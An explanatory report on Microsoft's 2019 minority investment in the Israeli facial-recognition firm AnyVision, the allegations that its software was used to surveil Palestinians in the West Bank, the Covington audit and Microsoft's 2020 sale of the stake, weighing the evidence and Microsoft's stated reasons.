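# Microsoft's 2020 sale of its AnyVision stake and its exit from minority investments in facial recognition

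## What did Microsoft invest in, and what did AnyVision promise in return?

In June 2019 Microsoft bought a minority stake (too small to give it control) in AnyVision, an Israeli maker of facial-recognition software later renamed Oosto. Microsoft invested through M12, its corporate venture fund, and AnyVision promised in return to follow the six ethical principles that Microsoft had published in December 2018 for its own facial-recognition work. In July 2019 the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker reported that the Israeli army was using AnyVision's software on Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to audit the company. They could not substantiate a breach of AnyVision's commitment, but in March 2020 Microsoft said it would sell its shares and make no more minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition.

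AnyVision sold quite different products as facial recognition, so whether Microsoft should have invested depends a good deal on what the software did.

### Checking a face and searching for one

Facial-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a mathematical model and scores how closely that model resembles another. In one-to-one matching, the software compares a person with a single stored picture, as when a phone unlocks or a border officer checks a passport. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a matching face. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested 189 algorithms on these tasks in 2019 and stressed that mistakes have different consequences in each. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has to try again, whereas a false match in a database search can put the wrong person on a list of people to investigate.

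AnyVision's main product, Better Tomorrow, was built to search camera footage for people on a watchlist. AnyVision's *Better Tomorrow Dashboard User Guide* (2019), dated four months before Microsoft's investment, describes a "tactical surveillance platform" that connects to a customer's cameras. The software looks for faces or bodies in each frame, extracts a model of each one, follows the person through later frames and compares the model with the watchlist of "persons of interest", whom the guide also calls suspects. If the similarity score (between 0 and 1) passes a threshold, the operator gets an alert. AnyVision recommended a threshold of 0.55 for searching a database and 0.375 for comparing two single images, presumably because a search makes many more comparisons and so has many more chances to match the wrong person.

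For each person on the watchlist, the same system kept a timeline of sightings, camera by camera, for 30 days by default. It also stored the faces of people who weren't on any list, so an operator who added someone later could search for that person's earlier movements. A setting called Privacy Mode stopped this storage, but AnyVision's marketing chief told reporters it was off by default. These details come from The Markup's *This Manual for a Popular Facial Recognition Tool Shows Just How Much* (2021), whose reporters found the manual among public records from a Texas school district. In a one-week trial in that district, the software made more than 164,000 detections and detected one student 1,100 times.

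SesaMe, the company's other product, did one-to-one checks on smartphones. Banks could build it into their apps to open accounts and approve payments, according to AnyVision's *Online Banking Services Guide*. Graef Group, a reseller, advertised it as comparing the photo on an identity document with a live selfie video.

The system at Israeli checkpoints also checked one face against one record, at least in the part that outsiders could observe. Ben Zion's *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings* describes Palestinian workers at the Qalandia crossing near Jerusalem placing an identity card on a scanner and facing a camera. The software then confirmed their identity and a turnstile opened. AnyVision confirmed to NPR that the software was its own, according to *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*. The photographs used for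 matching came from an Israeli biometric database that then held records of about 450,000 Palestinians. Solon's October 2019 investigation for NBC News, *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians*, reported that the technology was in use at 27 crossings.

AnyVision likened these gates to the ones at airports. The matching is similar, but people had less choice about using the gates, since workers could not pass Qalandia without the biometric card. The Israeli defence body responsible for civilian affairs in the West Bank declined to tell Ben Zion whether the data went anywhere else. The checkpoints were the part of its West Bank work that AnyVision acknowledged. The audit followed an allegation of a secret search of camera feeds across the territory, which is the sort of work done by Better Tomorrow rather than SesaMe.

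### A small share of a $74 million round

Microsoft started M12 in 2016 as Microsoft Ventures and funds it every year from its own balance sheet, so the money M12 invested was Microsoft's. Until its strategy changed in 2023, the fund operated more independently of Microsoft, invested across many fields and focused on financial returns, according to *Microsoft gave its venture fund $275 million this year to invest in* (Jones, 2024).

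M12 joined late in AnyVision's Series A, a start-up's first big round of venture capital. The German engineering group Bosch led the round, which AnyVision first announced in July 2018 at $28 million, according to Orbach's *Microsoft, DFJ Growth Back Tel Aviv-Based Computer Vision Startup AnyVision* (2019). Money from the chipmaker Qualcomm's venture fund, and apparently from Lightspeed Venture Partners, raised it to $43 million, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision reveals Series A investment details and announces two new offices*. On 18 June 2019, AnyVision announced the last investment, from investors that included M12, DFJ Growth and OG Technology Partners. It was $31 million, according to NoCamels' *Facial Recognition Tech Startup AnyVision Closes $74M Funding Round* (2019), and brought the total to $74 million. Forbes put the total at $78 million, as does Business & Human Rights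 Resource Centre's *Microsoft criticised for investing in Israeli facial recognition company allegedly conducting surveillance*, which doesn't explain the difference.

Some later coverage wrongly credits the whole sum to Microsoft. Windows Central's *Microsoft hires former US Attorney General to audit AnyVision's use of facial*, for instance, reports that M12 invested $74 million by itself. M12 joined only for the final $31 million and shared that with at least two other funds, so it must have paid less than that, and perhaps much less. AnyVision's press release gives no amount for any single investor, and neither company appears ever to have disclosed what M12 paid or what percentage it received.

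The powers of a shareholder this size depend mostly on what it negotiates. Venture investors usually get information rights, meaning regular accounts and budgets. They sometimes get a seat on the board, or an observer who attends without a vote, and they often hold a veto over a few financial matters such as a sale of the company. They can also ask for covenants, which are contractual promises by the company to do or avoid something. Even with these rights, a minority investor cannot by itself dismiss the chief executive or turn away a customer, and it has no right to inspect a customer's installation unless a contract grants one. If the customer is an army, it may refuse an inspection even when the investor's contract with the supplier provides for one. The press release mentions no board seat for M12. The controls on the software's use that Microsoft described publicly were AnyVision's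 promise to follow the principles and, by October 2019, a right to audit the company and a board-level compliance review that Microsoft had requested.

### Six principles for a different kind of company

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the principles in December 2018 in *Facial recognition*, a long post that mainly argued for legislation. He warned that a government with enough cameras and computing power "could follow anyone anywhere", and proposed that police should need a court order, except in emergencies, to continuously surveil a specified person in public. Six months later, M12 invested in a company whose leading product could follow specified people from camera to camera. The investment did not in itself contradict Smith's position, since he wanted to regulate such tools rather than ban them, but it made the rules very important.

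As Microsoft published them, the principles commit the company to the following.

| Principle | What Microsoft undertook |
|---|---|
| Fairness | To "work to" develop and deploy the technology in a way that "strives to" treat everyone fairly |
| Transparency | To document and communicate what the technology can and cannot do |
| Accountability | To "encourage and help" customers to keep appropriate human control over uses with serious consequences |
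| Non-discrimination | To "prohibit in our terms of service" its use for unlawful discrimination |
| Notice and consent | To "encourage" private-sector customers to give notice and obtain consent |
| Lawful surveillance | To "advocate for" safeguards in law-enforcement surveillance, and to "not deploy" the technology where "we believe" it will put democratic freedoms at risk |

Most of the principles use verbs of effort, such as "strive", "encourage", "help" and "advocate", so a supplier can keep its word even if its customers do the opposite. The non-discrimination principle is firmer, but it requires only a contract clause against unlawful discrimination. That clause may exclude little when the customer is a government that also makes the law. The notice and consent principle applies only to private-sector customers, so it doesn't cover a military checkpoint.

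"Will not deploy" is the one phrase in the list that commits Microsoft to withholding the technology from a whole class of uses. Its meaning is clear enough for a company that builds facial recognition and sells it to customers, but not for a part-owner. If the "we" in the sentence still means Microsoft, the principle does not apply to AnyVision, because M12 supplied money and Microsoft deployed nothing. M12's position was that AnyVision had adopted the principles itself, so "we" now meant AnyVision.

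On that reading, it is hard to say who deploys what. Customers could run Better Tomorrow on their own servers, where they chose the cameras and wrote the watchlists. The promise hardly bound AnyVision if only the customer deploys the software. If selling it also counts as deploying it, AnyVision had to judge every sale in advance by what the buyer might do. The promise also depends on what "we believe", meaning what AnyVision believed. The company said the checkpoints worked "in the same way and for the same purposes" as airport systems, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision reevaluates biometrics business in Hong Kong, defends Israeli army work*. If AnyVision sincerely believed that, it could supply every crossing in the West Bank and consider its promise kept, whatever Microsoft thought.

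Smith's post discussed court orders, probable cause and the US Supreme Court. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli movement restrictions and surveillance without Israeli citizenship or a vote, so it was unclear how a principle about law enforcement and democratic freedoms applied to them. Microsoft partly answered this question in October 2019, when a spokesman told Solon that mass surveillance of the kind alleged would violate the principles. He did not say whether the checkpoints were acceptable.

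### The promise and the means of checking it

Criticism of the investment began before the NBC investigation. In August 2019 Forbes quoted Shankar Narayan, director of the technology and liberty project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Washington state. Narayan was not surprised by the deal and saw "a demonstrable gap between action and rhetoric" at most big technology companies and at Microsoft in particular. Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial recognition deployment controversy pulls in Microsoft* notes that the ACLU and Microsoft were then backing competing bills on facial recognition, so Narayan was also Microsoft's opponent in a dispute over legislation.

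Narayan's more useful contribution was to ask how far AETHER, Microsoft's internal advisory board on AI ethics, had looked into the investment. The question appears in AURDIP's *Human Rights Groups Slam Microsoft for Investing in Israeli Face-recognition Company*, a repost of a Haaretz article. It was a good question because the fund chose its investments with some independence from Microsoft.

M12's *Response from Microsoft* (2019) is a one-paragraph reply, dated 18 August, to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks the human-rights conduct of companies. M12 wrote that AnyVision "agreed to comply with Microsoft's facial recognition principles as part of M12's investment". It also restated Microsoft's support for regulation and linked to the principles, but did not explain how anyone would check AnyVision's compliance.

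M12 also told NPR that month that the commitment was "backed-up by verification mechanisms which we are discussing with them", so the two sides were still discussing those mechanisms two months after the round had closed. By October Microsoft was telling Solon that it had audit rights over AnyVision, that a third-party audit was going ahead and that AnyVision had agreed to a board-level compliance review. The June contract may have given Microsoft a general right to audit, with the details worked out over the summer, or Microsoft may have obtained its audit rights, or the useful part of them, only after TheMarker's report. Both explanations fit the statements equally well, and there is no way to tell which is right without the contract. However, a fund that already held a detailed right of inspection in August would have had good reason to mention it.

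Solon also asked how Microsoft defined the principles and how it had verified AnyVision's compliance before investing, but Microsoft declined to explain. AnyVision said it had reviewed all its customers and uses against Microsoft's standards and found no violation, but did not give specifics of how it did so. Some vetting may well have taken place before June 2019, though neither company has described any. The checkpoint system had begun rolling out in late 2018, so a reviewer who asked AnyVision about its government customers could have learned of it.

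At the end of the affair, M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) first named the written standard that the lawyers had used to assess AnyVision, the "Microsoft Global Finance Portfolio Company Pledge on Facial Recognition". The title suggests a standard form for companies in which Microsoft held shares, and someone drafting such a form would have had to decide what "deploy" means for a company that sells software to others. Microsoft does not appear to have published the text, so it is not known whether the Pledge repeated the six principles word for word or adapted them, when AnyVision signed it, or whether it covered sales to armies as well as to police.

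## What was AnyVision accused of, and what did the audit find?

AnyVision was accused of supplying the software for a secret project in which the Israeli army watched for people through cameras across the West Bank. The company denied it. Covington & Burling, the US law firm that Microsoft hired to investigate, reported in March 2020 that the available evidence showed no mass surveillance program there. As far as published accounts show, the lawyers got their evidence mainly from AnyVision's own staff, records and offices, so the audit is better evidence about the company than about what the army did with its software.

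### Two projects for the army

TheMarker's *This Israeli Face-recognition Startup Is Secretly Tracking Palestinians* came out about a month after Microsoft's investment and described two projects. One was the system of work-permit checks at the 27 crossings, which was already public because the army had announced the crossings in February. In the other, "much more confidential" project, according to TheMarker, cameras deep inside the West Bank, far from the crossings, used facial recognition to spot and monitor potential Palestinian attackers. The newspaper did not say how it had learned this.

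AnyVision acknowledged the checkpoints within weeks. In an August blog post quoted by Solon, it wrote that its technology shortened waiting times and helped to "detect and deter persons who have committed unlawful activities". Detecting them doesn't require a wider search of faces, although it sounds like more than matching a face to an identity card. Once a gate has confirmed who someone is, a soldier can look up the name on a list of wanted people.

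Eylon Etshtein, AnyVision's chief executive, told TheMarker that nobody except China did mass surveillance and that he sold only to democracies. When the newspaper objected that Israel does not govern the West Bank democratically, he called this "a huge dilemma" and said he was not the person to ask. TheMarker also cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's investment had been delayed while AnyVision made sure its technology met Microsoft's ethical standards. The two companies probably discussed ethics before the deal, but the Bloomberg report doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft looked into AnyVision's work for the army.

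### NBC's evidence

In October 2019 five sources told Solon that AnyVision's software powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. One of them said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", with "Ayosh" referring to the occupied territories and "Google" to the ability to search for people. Google itself was not involved. Solon did not say what jobs the five had held or how many had seen the project first-hand. She also interviewed several former employees, who said they had left over broken promises about bonuses as well as ethical doubts. They had a grievance against the company, though their accounts may be true, and it is unclear whether any of them were among the five sources.

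The story has some independent support. NBC saw a photograph of AnyVision's team accepting the Israel Defense Prize in 2018, along with a certificate praising the company's "direct contribution to the prevention of terror attacks". At the ceremony, the defence minister credited the unnamed winner with preventing "hundreds of terror attacks" by using "large amounts of data". The public announcement left out AnyVision's name because the project was classified.

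The prize is good evidence that AnyVision did secret security work that Israel valued highly. The checkpoint gates are a poor explanation for the prize, since their rollout began only in late 2018 and checking work permits seems an unlikely way to stop hundreds of attacks. But the passages NBC quoted from the certificate and the speech do not mention the West Bank or a camera network. Only NBC's sources connect the prize to Google Ayosh, and AnyVision might have won it for something else.

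A separate allegation was that Israeli police had used AnyVision's software to track suspects in East Jerusalem. NBC also obtained a related demonstration video of what appeared to be live camera feeds of people walking through Jerusalem, including children and women in hijabs. Haaretz's *Israeli Face-recognition Startup Used in East Jerusalem, NBC Investigation Finds* places the footage around Damascus Gate, a main entrance to the Old City. Somebody must have given AnyVision the footage or access to the cameras, but a sales demonstration can't establish whether the police went on to use the system.

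### AnyVision's changing replies

Etshtein first told Solon that he knew nothing of Google Ayosh. He threatened to sue NBC, disputed that the West Bank was occupied and suggested that a Palestinian activist group was paying for the story. AnyVision then apologised in writing and said that a private company could not speak on behalf of any country or institution. Days later it changed its answer again, "affirmatively denying" involvement in any project beyond the checkpoints. It said only that the Jerusalem video did not reflect an "ongoing customer relationship" with the police, which does not rule out a past one.

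AnyVision's fullest denial came after NBC had published its report. In a statement printed in Biometric Update's *AnyVision exec responds to facial recognition controversy*, Max Constant, the chief commercial officer, called the coverage "factually incorrect". He wrote that nobody was using the software for surveillance in the West Bank or Gaza, and that Israeli police were not using it to track suspects in East Jerusalem. He added that AnyVision had no access to any data from its technology's use. If so, the company would have had trouble knowing what an army did with the software. Constant wrote that AnyVision monitored and enforced the terms of its contracts, but he did not explain how it could do this without seeing the data.

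AnyVision's meaning of "surveillance" also matters, because the company had relied on a narrow definition before. Haaretz reports that AnyVision lost a lawsuit in 2017 over cameras for a Jerusalem football stadium. AnyVision wanted the tender to include facial recognition, but the public body running the tender objected that this would require an illegal biometric database. AnyVision answered that its system held no biometric data, only a "non-biometric mathematic model" of each face. The public body replied that this was the same method under another name, and the court sided with it.

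None of this proves the allegation. Secrecy rules could prevent a small company from confirming or denying anything about a classified customer, so it might give confused answers whether or not the story is true. The Israeli army could have settled the matter but declined to comment.

### How the audit worked

In October, Microsoft told Solon, "If we discover any violation of our principles, we will end our relationship." In November, Solon (2019) reported in *Microsoft asks Eric Holder to audit AnyVision over use of facial recognition* that Holder, who had been US Attorney General under Barack Obama and now worked at Covington, was leading a team of former federal prosecutors in the audit. Microsoft promised a quick and thorough review with "on the ground interviews".

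The audit's question was narrower than the six principles. Holder's team had to determine whether uses of AnyVision's technology complied with Microsoft's principles against using facial recognition for mass surveillance, according to *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* (O'Brien, 2020). The published principles do not contain the phrase "mass surveillance". The closest one rules out deployments that put democratic freedoms at risk, and a technology could endanger those freedoms without watching a whole population. The formal standard was the Pledge, which was apparently unpublished and may or may not have been broader.

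Covington interviewed AnyVision employees and third parties, and reviewed company records, technical specifications and product demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*. O'Brien adds that the records included accounts and that the team visited AnyVision's premises in Holon, near Tel Aviv. No press report on the audit mentions Covington inspecting an army control room or the cameras in the West Bank. None identifies the third parties, so it isn't known whether they included soldiers, Defence Ministry officials or any of NBC's sources.

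Accounts can show whether the Defence Ministry paid AnyVision and roughly how much, but an invoice for software licences may not list where the cameras are. Specifications and demonstrations can show what a product does, but nobody disputed that Better Tomorrow could pick out people on a watchlist from camera feeds. Interviews could fill these gaps if the people who knew about a classified project were free to describe it to American lawyers.

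Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy*, which draws on NBC's reporting, says Covington acknowledged that legal restrictions on disclosing sensitive information had limited its review in some respects. Windows Central doesn't name the laws, but Israeli secrecy rules seem the most likely. Such rules would have hampered the lawyers most on the one project that everybody described as secret. Microsoft and AnyVision did not mention the restrictions in the joint statement they published with Covington's summary.

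### What the evidence can support

Lazaroff's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition firm AnyVision* reports that Covington confirmed the use of AnyVision's technology at checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank. From the available evidence, Covington concluded that AnyVision's software was not powering a mass surveillance program in the West Bank and never had. According to the joint statement published by M12, it also "could not substantiate a breach" of the Pledge.

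The last of these claims is modest. Investigators who don't find enough proof of a breach can truthfully say that they could not substantiate one, even if they were unable to look everywhere. The claim that the technology has never powered such a program is much stronger, because it covers everything the army had done with the software. Covington could have justified it by accounting for every copy that AnyVision had supplied to the Israeli security services and checking what each copy did. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did this, and customers could run Better Tomorrow on their own servers, where AnyVision could not see how they used it.

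The joint statement says that the evidence showed no such program and that "as such" Covington could not substantiate a breach. That inference is odd, because if the lawyers had established that there was no program, they could have said that AnyVision had complied with the Pledge on this point. Lawyers who had found nothing but knew their view was incomplete would be likely to write "could not substantiate", and that wording fits the methods better than the claim that there was no program.

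The term "mass surveillance program" also narrows the denial. TheMarker had described cameras that looked for potential attackers, and Solon had written of a "secret military surveillance project". The charge of *mass* surveillance against AnyVision's project came from Microsoft's spokesman, who said that such surveillance would violate the principles. A system that compares every passer-by with a list of suspects might count as targeted, because it looks for particular people, or as mass surveillance, because it has to scan everybody to find them. In *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Amnesty International takes the second view of all one-to-many facial recognition. If Covington took the first, AnyVision could have supplied much of what TheMarker described without contradicting the audit.

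Yael Berda, a Harvard researcher who had spoken to former Israeli officials, estimated in 2007 that Israel wanted to monitor about 200,000 potential terrorists in the West Bank, then around a fifth of the male population there. She told Solon that some were on the watchlist for reasons such as living in a village where the militant group Hamas was popular. Nobody has shown that AnyVision's software used this list, but searching for that many people would be hard to call targeted.

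The audit still makes a large and continuing role for AnyVision less likely. Regular support for a large project would probably have left traces in the company's accounts, its engineers' time and its correspondence, and former prosecutors with access to the company had a better chance of finding them than any journalist. AnyVision would also have taken a serious risk by lying to them. But the audit is weak evidence against a smaller or earlier project that the people involved could not legally discuss. The evidence that AnyVision was involved comes from five anonymous sources, TheMarker's earlier report and a prize that AnyVision's checkpoint work does not explain well. Neither the joint statement nor the press accounts of Covington's summary mention the prize.

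Covington was also not a disinterested party in the way a court or regulator would be. Microsoft chose the firm and hired it again in 2025 to review the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud services, as Microsoft (2025) announced. That is normal for a corporate investigation and no reason to think the findings dishonest, but it means readers need to see the evidence to judge the conclusions, and the companies published only a summary.

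### The checkpoints and East Jerusalem

Covington confirmed that AnyVision's technology was used at checkpoints but found no breach. The joint statement does not explain why, but the finding is largely explained by the question Covington had to answer, which was about mass surveillance. A gate that checks one worker against one record isn't mass surveillance in the usual sense, so the crossings could pass that test however much the workers disliked them.

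A broader standard might have led to a different finding. Constant had said that the gates made entry and exit easier for "ALL individuals", but Solon reported that Israelis drove through separate West Bank checkpoints without this screening. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, told her that face recognition at the checkpoints would make the occupation more sustainable. He objects to the checkpoints themselves, so shorter queues don't address his concern. Shankar Narayan of the ACLU found it hard to see how using the technology on a "captive population" could comply with Microsoft's principles. Covington's finding was about mass surveillance, so it doesn't refute either criticism.

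East Jerusalem is a bigger gap. Israel has annexed it, but most other countries regard it as part of the occupied West Bank. In its published conclusion, Covington refers to "the West Bank" without saying whether that includes East Jerusalem. The distinction matters because, according to Haaretz, the army operates under military law in the West Bank, but in Jerusalem only the police or the Shin Bet security service could lawfully run such a system on Israeli citizens. Israel Police told Haaretz that it had no facial recognition system in East Jerusalem. That denial doesn't cover the Shin Bet, and the quoted findings don't address the police allegation or the video.

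### What later investigators found

Amnesty International investigated facial recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem in 2022, using interviews with residents, soldiers' testimony and surveys of cameras. It described a system in Hebron called Red Wolf, which recognises Palestinians at checkpoints inside the city, often before they show any document, and adds unfamiliar faces to its database. Soldiers there also carried Blue Wolf, a phone app for photographing and identifying people. According to Amnesty, the police camera network in Jerusalem's Old City, Mabat 2000, was upgraded in 2018 to support facial recognition. If so, that is hard to reconcile with what the police told Haaretz a year later.

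Israel did use facial recognition on Palestinians well beyond the crossings. Some of it was already in place at the time of the dispute. Amnesty cites a 2019 UN count of six checkpoints within Hebron that had the technology. This makes TheMarker's general picture more plausible, but it doesn't settle the dispute over AnyVision, because Amnesty wrote that it could not say with certainty which companies supplied the facial recognition tools. The two vendors it singled out, Hikvision and TKH Security, had sold cameras found in East Jerusalem, and Amnesty only suspected that those cameras were linked to Mabat 2000. Its research also did not cover one-to-one identity checks, the use that AnyVision admitted.

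## Why did Microsoft sell after an audit that found no breach?

Microsoft's stated reason was that a minority shareholder has too little control over how customers use a company's technology. That reason applied even if AnyVision had done nothing wrong, so Microsoft could clear the company and announce its exit at the same time. It was a good reason not to invest, but a less convincing one for selling in March 2020, because the sale ended what little control Microsoft had. Campaigners had also been demanding a sale for months, and no public evidence shows how much they influenced the decision.

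### The statement of 27 March 2020

The two companies announced the sale together in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020). They wrote that they had agreed it was "in the best interest of both enterprises". In October Microsoft had threatened to end the relationship if it found a violation. It had found none, so it needed another reason to leave. AnyVision lost a famous shareholder, but the announcement let it show customers that a former US attorney general had cleared it. It posted the same text on its own website as Oosto's *Ethics Update*.

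The reason for the sale was Microsoft's alone. The audit had "reinforced the challenges" of holding a minority stake in a company that sells sensitive technology, since such stakes generally do not give Microsoft the oversight or control it has over its own technology. The word "reinforced" suggests that Microsoft already knew about the problem, which would have been hard to miss with so small a stake. CTech's *What went wrong at AnyVision?* puts the company's 2019 valuation at $500 million. At that price, the $31 million that M12 and its co-investors paid would have bought about 6 percent of AnyVision, and M12 would have held only part of that.

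Microsoft then announced a worldwide policy of ending minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition and focusing on "commercial relationships", its term for dealing with other parties by contract, for instance as their supplier. Its reason, that a small shareholder has little control over a company, applies equally to companies that sell spyware or military drones, but Microsoft announced a rule only for facial recognition.

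The audit's result is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's reason for selling, which was that a minority stake gave it too little oversight. Either Microsoft's rights as a shareholder had given it fairly good oversight, or Covington could not have seen enough to establish that AnyVision's software had never powered a mass surveillance program. Microsoft's best answer would be that the audit took months and covered only what AnyVision had already done, so Microsoft would still have had no say over the company's next customer.

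### Which investments the policy covered

As Microsoft worded it, the policy applies to minority stakes in companies that sell facial recognition. Microsoft could still buy such a company outright, sell it cloud computing or buy its products. Microsoft also said its own work on facial recognition would not change, according to a Reuters report that iTnews republished as *Microsoft to divest AnyVision stake, end face recognition investing*.

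Journalists disagreed about what it meant to "end" minority investments. Reuters took it to mean that Microsoft would make no new ones, while Lazaroff, in the Jerusalem Post, took it to mean that Microsoft would also give up those it had. Globes' *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake* reported that Microsoft would invest only in companies with which it also had commercial dealings. Globes added that Microsoft had such dealings with AnyVision, so the policy it described would not explain the sale. The joint statement doesn't support Globes' version, because Microsoft presented commercial relationships as an alternative to minority stakes, not as a condition for holding them.

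The investment in Onfido, a British company, is a useful test of Microsoft's policy. Onfido's software compares the photograph on an identity document with a selfie, and M12 had been a shareholder since at least 2017. In mid-April 2020, less than three weeks after Microsoft announced the policy, Onfido raised $100 million, and VentureBeat listed M12 among the investors. Heles (2020), in *Onfido obtains $100m*, repeated this, citing VentureBeat, and called Onfido a developer of facial biometrics software. Enterprise Times (2020) said it was unclear who had joined the lead investor in the round, but reported that M12 still had its stake.

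If VentureBeat was right, M12 put new money into a face-matching company just after Microsoft gave up such investments. M12 may have committed the money before 27 March. Microsoft may also have regarded Onfido as an identity-checking company and so outside the policy. That would be a narrow reading, since one-to-one matching is an ordinary form of facial recognition and AnyVision's own SesaMe did much the same job. But it would at least make sense of the policy, because critics worried far more about searches of crowds than about face checks for opening a bank account. Microsoft does not appear to have explained this, or to have named any other stake it sold under the policy.

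Few details of the AnyVision sale itself are public. A Microsoft spokesman could not tell Reuters when it would happen or who would buy the shares, and neither company appears to have since disclosed the buyer, the price or the completion date. The sale probably went through, because CTech's *Facial recognition firm Oosto, formerly AnyVision, sold for $125M after raising $352M* reports that M12 withdrew from the company.

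### A shareholder's powers and a supplier's

The table compares what Microsoft could do as a shareholder in AnyVision with what it can do when it supplies its own technology.

| Task | As a shareholder in AnyVision | As a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | AnyVision signed the Pledge, but its customers promised Microsoft nothing | Terms of service bind the customer directly |
| Choosing customers | AnyVision chose them | Microsoft can turn a customer down |
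| Checking | Microsoft could audit AnyVision | Microsoft has its own billing and usage records for cloud services |
| Responding to misuse | Microsoft could sell its shares | Microsoft can switch off a cloud service |

A supplier's main advantage over a minority investor is its contract with the user. The Israeli army had no agreement with Microsoft over AnyVision's software, so Microsoft could only press AnyVision to press the army. A supplier can also refuse to sell. Reuters reported that Microsoft had declined a facial-recognition deal for the capital of a country that Freedom House, a US group that rates political freedom, considered not free. In June 2022 Microsoft introduced Limited Access, which requires customers to apply and get approval before using its facial-recognition services. Microsoft did not have this system in March 2020, so its argument that a supplier has more control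 than a minority investor was weaker when it first made it.

Much of the supplier's power, though, comes from running the software on its own computers. Microsoft can switch off a cloud service because it runs in Microsoft's data centres, but it has much less power over a program installed on a customer's own servers. If Microsoft itself had sold Better Tomorrow to the army that way, it would have had a contract it could enforce, but little idea whether the army was complying.

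A more direct objection to the sale is that it gave up the audit right and changed nothing about AnyVision's conduct. Microsoft's rights presumably ended with its shareholding, since neither company announced that the Pledge or the right to audit would continue. Microsoft could have asked AnyVision to renew its promise in a separate contract, or looked for a buyer willing to take over the auditing. Perhaps it tried, but the joint statement mentions neither. Selling shares to another investor doesn't take money out of a company, because the buyer pays the seller. The sale also left the army with whatever software it had.

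In Microsoft's defence, the rights it gave up may have been of little use. A second audit would probably have faced the same legal restrictions as the first, and a threat to withhold further investment would have worked only if AnyVision needed Microsoft's money.

### AnyVision after the sale

AnyVision was able to raise money without Microsoft. In September 2020 it raised $43 million from existing investors, according to Globes' *Israeli facial recognition co AnyVision raises $43m*. In July 2021 it raised another $235 million, more than three times the size of the round Microsoft had joined. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and the investment firm Eldridge led the 2021 round, as Euronews (2021) reported.

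After Microsoft sold its stake, AnyVision moved its military work into a joint venture with Rafael, an Israeli arms maker. Globes reported in September 2020 that AnyVision's shareholders were in advanced talks on the deal, which would leave AnyVision with its commercial and homeland-security business. The venture became SightX, half-owned by Rafael. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics planned for AnyVision JV's first drones for military use*, its purpose was to build military products with AnyVision's computer vision. It isn't clear which company took over the checkpoint software, which could count as defence or as homeland security. Nobody has shown that Microsoft's exit caused the split, and a shareholder with a few percent might not have been able to stop it. But Microsoft had given up its right to inspect AnyVision just before the split.

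AnyVision renamed itself Oosto in October 2021, partly because the word had no existing associations, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision rebrands as Oosto and widens computer vision safety focus*. Oosto (2025) announced in January 2025 that Metropolis, an American parking company, had bought it. CTech put the price at $125 million, mostly in Metropolis shares, and reported that Oosto had raised $352 million and had annual revenue of about $10 million. Metropolis wants cameras to recognise customers as they arrive at garages, fuel stations, hotels and shops, according to Fortune (2026).

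CTech attributes AnyVision's decline partly to the damage the West Bank allegations did to its reputation, and partly to products that were too expensive and hard to use. Microsoft's very public exit probably made the damage to its reputation worse, but AnyVision still raised $278 million in the sixteen months after the announcement.

### Did the campaign force the sale?

Jewish Voice for Peace, an American group that supports Palestinian rights, started the #DropAnyVision campaign in the summer of 2019 and later worked with the groups MPower Change and SumOfUs, according to Mondoweiss (2020). The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, says in *Microsoft divests from the Israeli occupation* that it organised an appeal by investors, some of them large institutions, and raised the matter at Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2019. In late January activists went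 to Microsoft's headquarters with a petition that they said had more than 75,000 signatures. At least one Microsoft software engineer publicly supported them.

The campaigners claimed victory the day after the announcement. Jewish Voice for Peace's *Microsoft drops AnyVision* (2020) also credits the signatures with forcing Microsoft to order the audit. That is doubtful, because Microsoft had told Solon in October that an audit was going ahead, three months before the activists delivered the signatures. The wider campaign may have helped, but TheMarker's report and NBC's questions had already given Microsoft enough reason to investigate.

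The campaigners have a better case on the sale itself. Microsoft had publicly named one condition for leaving, a violation of its principles, and it left although the audit had found none. It gave its lack of control as the reason for selling, but it had accepted that when it bought the shares in 2019. Between the purchase and the sale, it had gone through an audit, but also months of bad publicity over an investment that was tiny by its standards. The Onfido investment also fits the campaigners' explanation, since M12 apparently kept its stake in that face-matching company, which had attracted no comparable protest.

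However, the campaign wanted Microsoft to drop one company, and Microsoft gave up minority investments in facial recognition altogether. This suggests that Microsoft was acting on a general worry about its lack of control over such companies. The policy could also have been a convenient way to give in, because a worldwide rule let Microsoft leave an Israeli company without accepting the accusations against that company or appearing to join a boycott of Israel. The boycott movement still celebrated the sale as its own success.

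AFSC went further, calling the audit a sham and taking the sale as a sign that Microsoft knew the checkpoints were harming Palestinians. But an investor might also sell because it can't find out whether an allegation is true, or because it is tired of being asked about it, so the sale can't show what Microsoft knew.

Microsoft probably sold for both reasons. Public pressure made its lack of control embarrassing, and selling was an easy way to end the embarrassment. The timing of the sale is consistent with this, but it would also fit a decision based only on the audit team's advice. Internal correspondence or an account by someone involved in the decision could settle the question, but neither appears to be public.

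### The Azure investigation of 2025

Five years later, Microsoft's work for the Israeli military was a better test of its argument that contracts give it more oversight than shares do. Microsoft sold the Israeli Defence Ministry software, cloud computing and AI services under what it called a "standard commercial relationship". If the argument was right, Microsoft should have known more about what this customer was doing than it had known about AnyVision.

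In May 2025, after employees had raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

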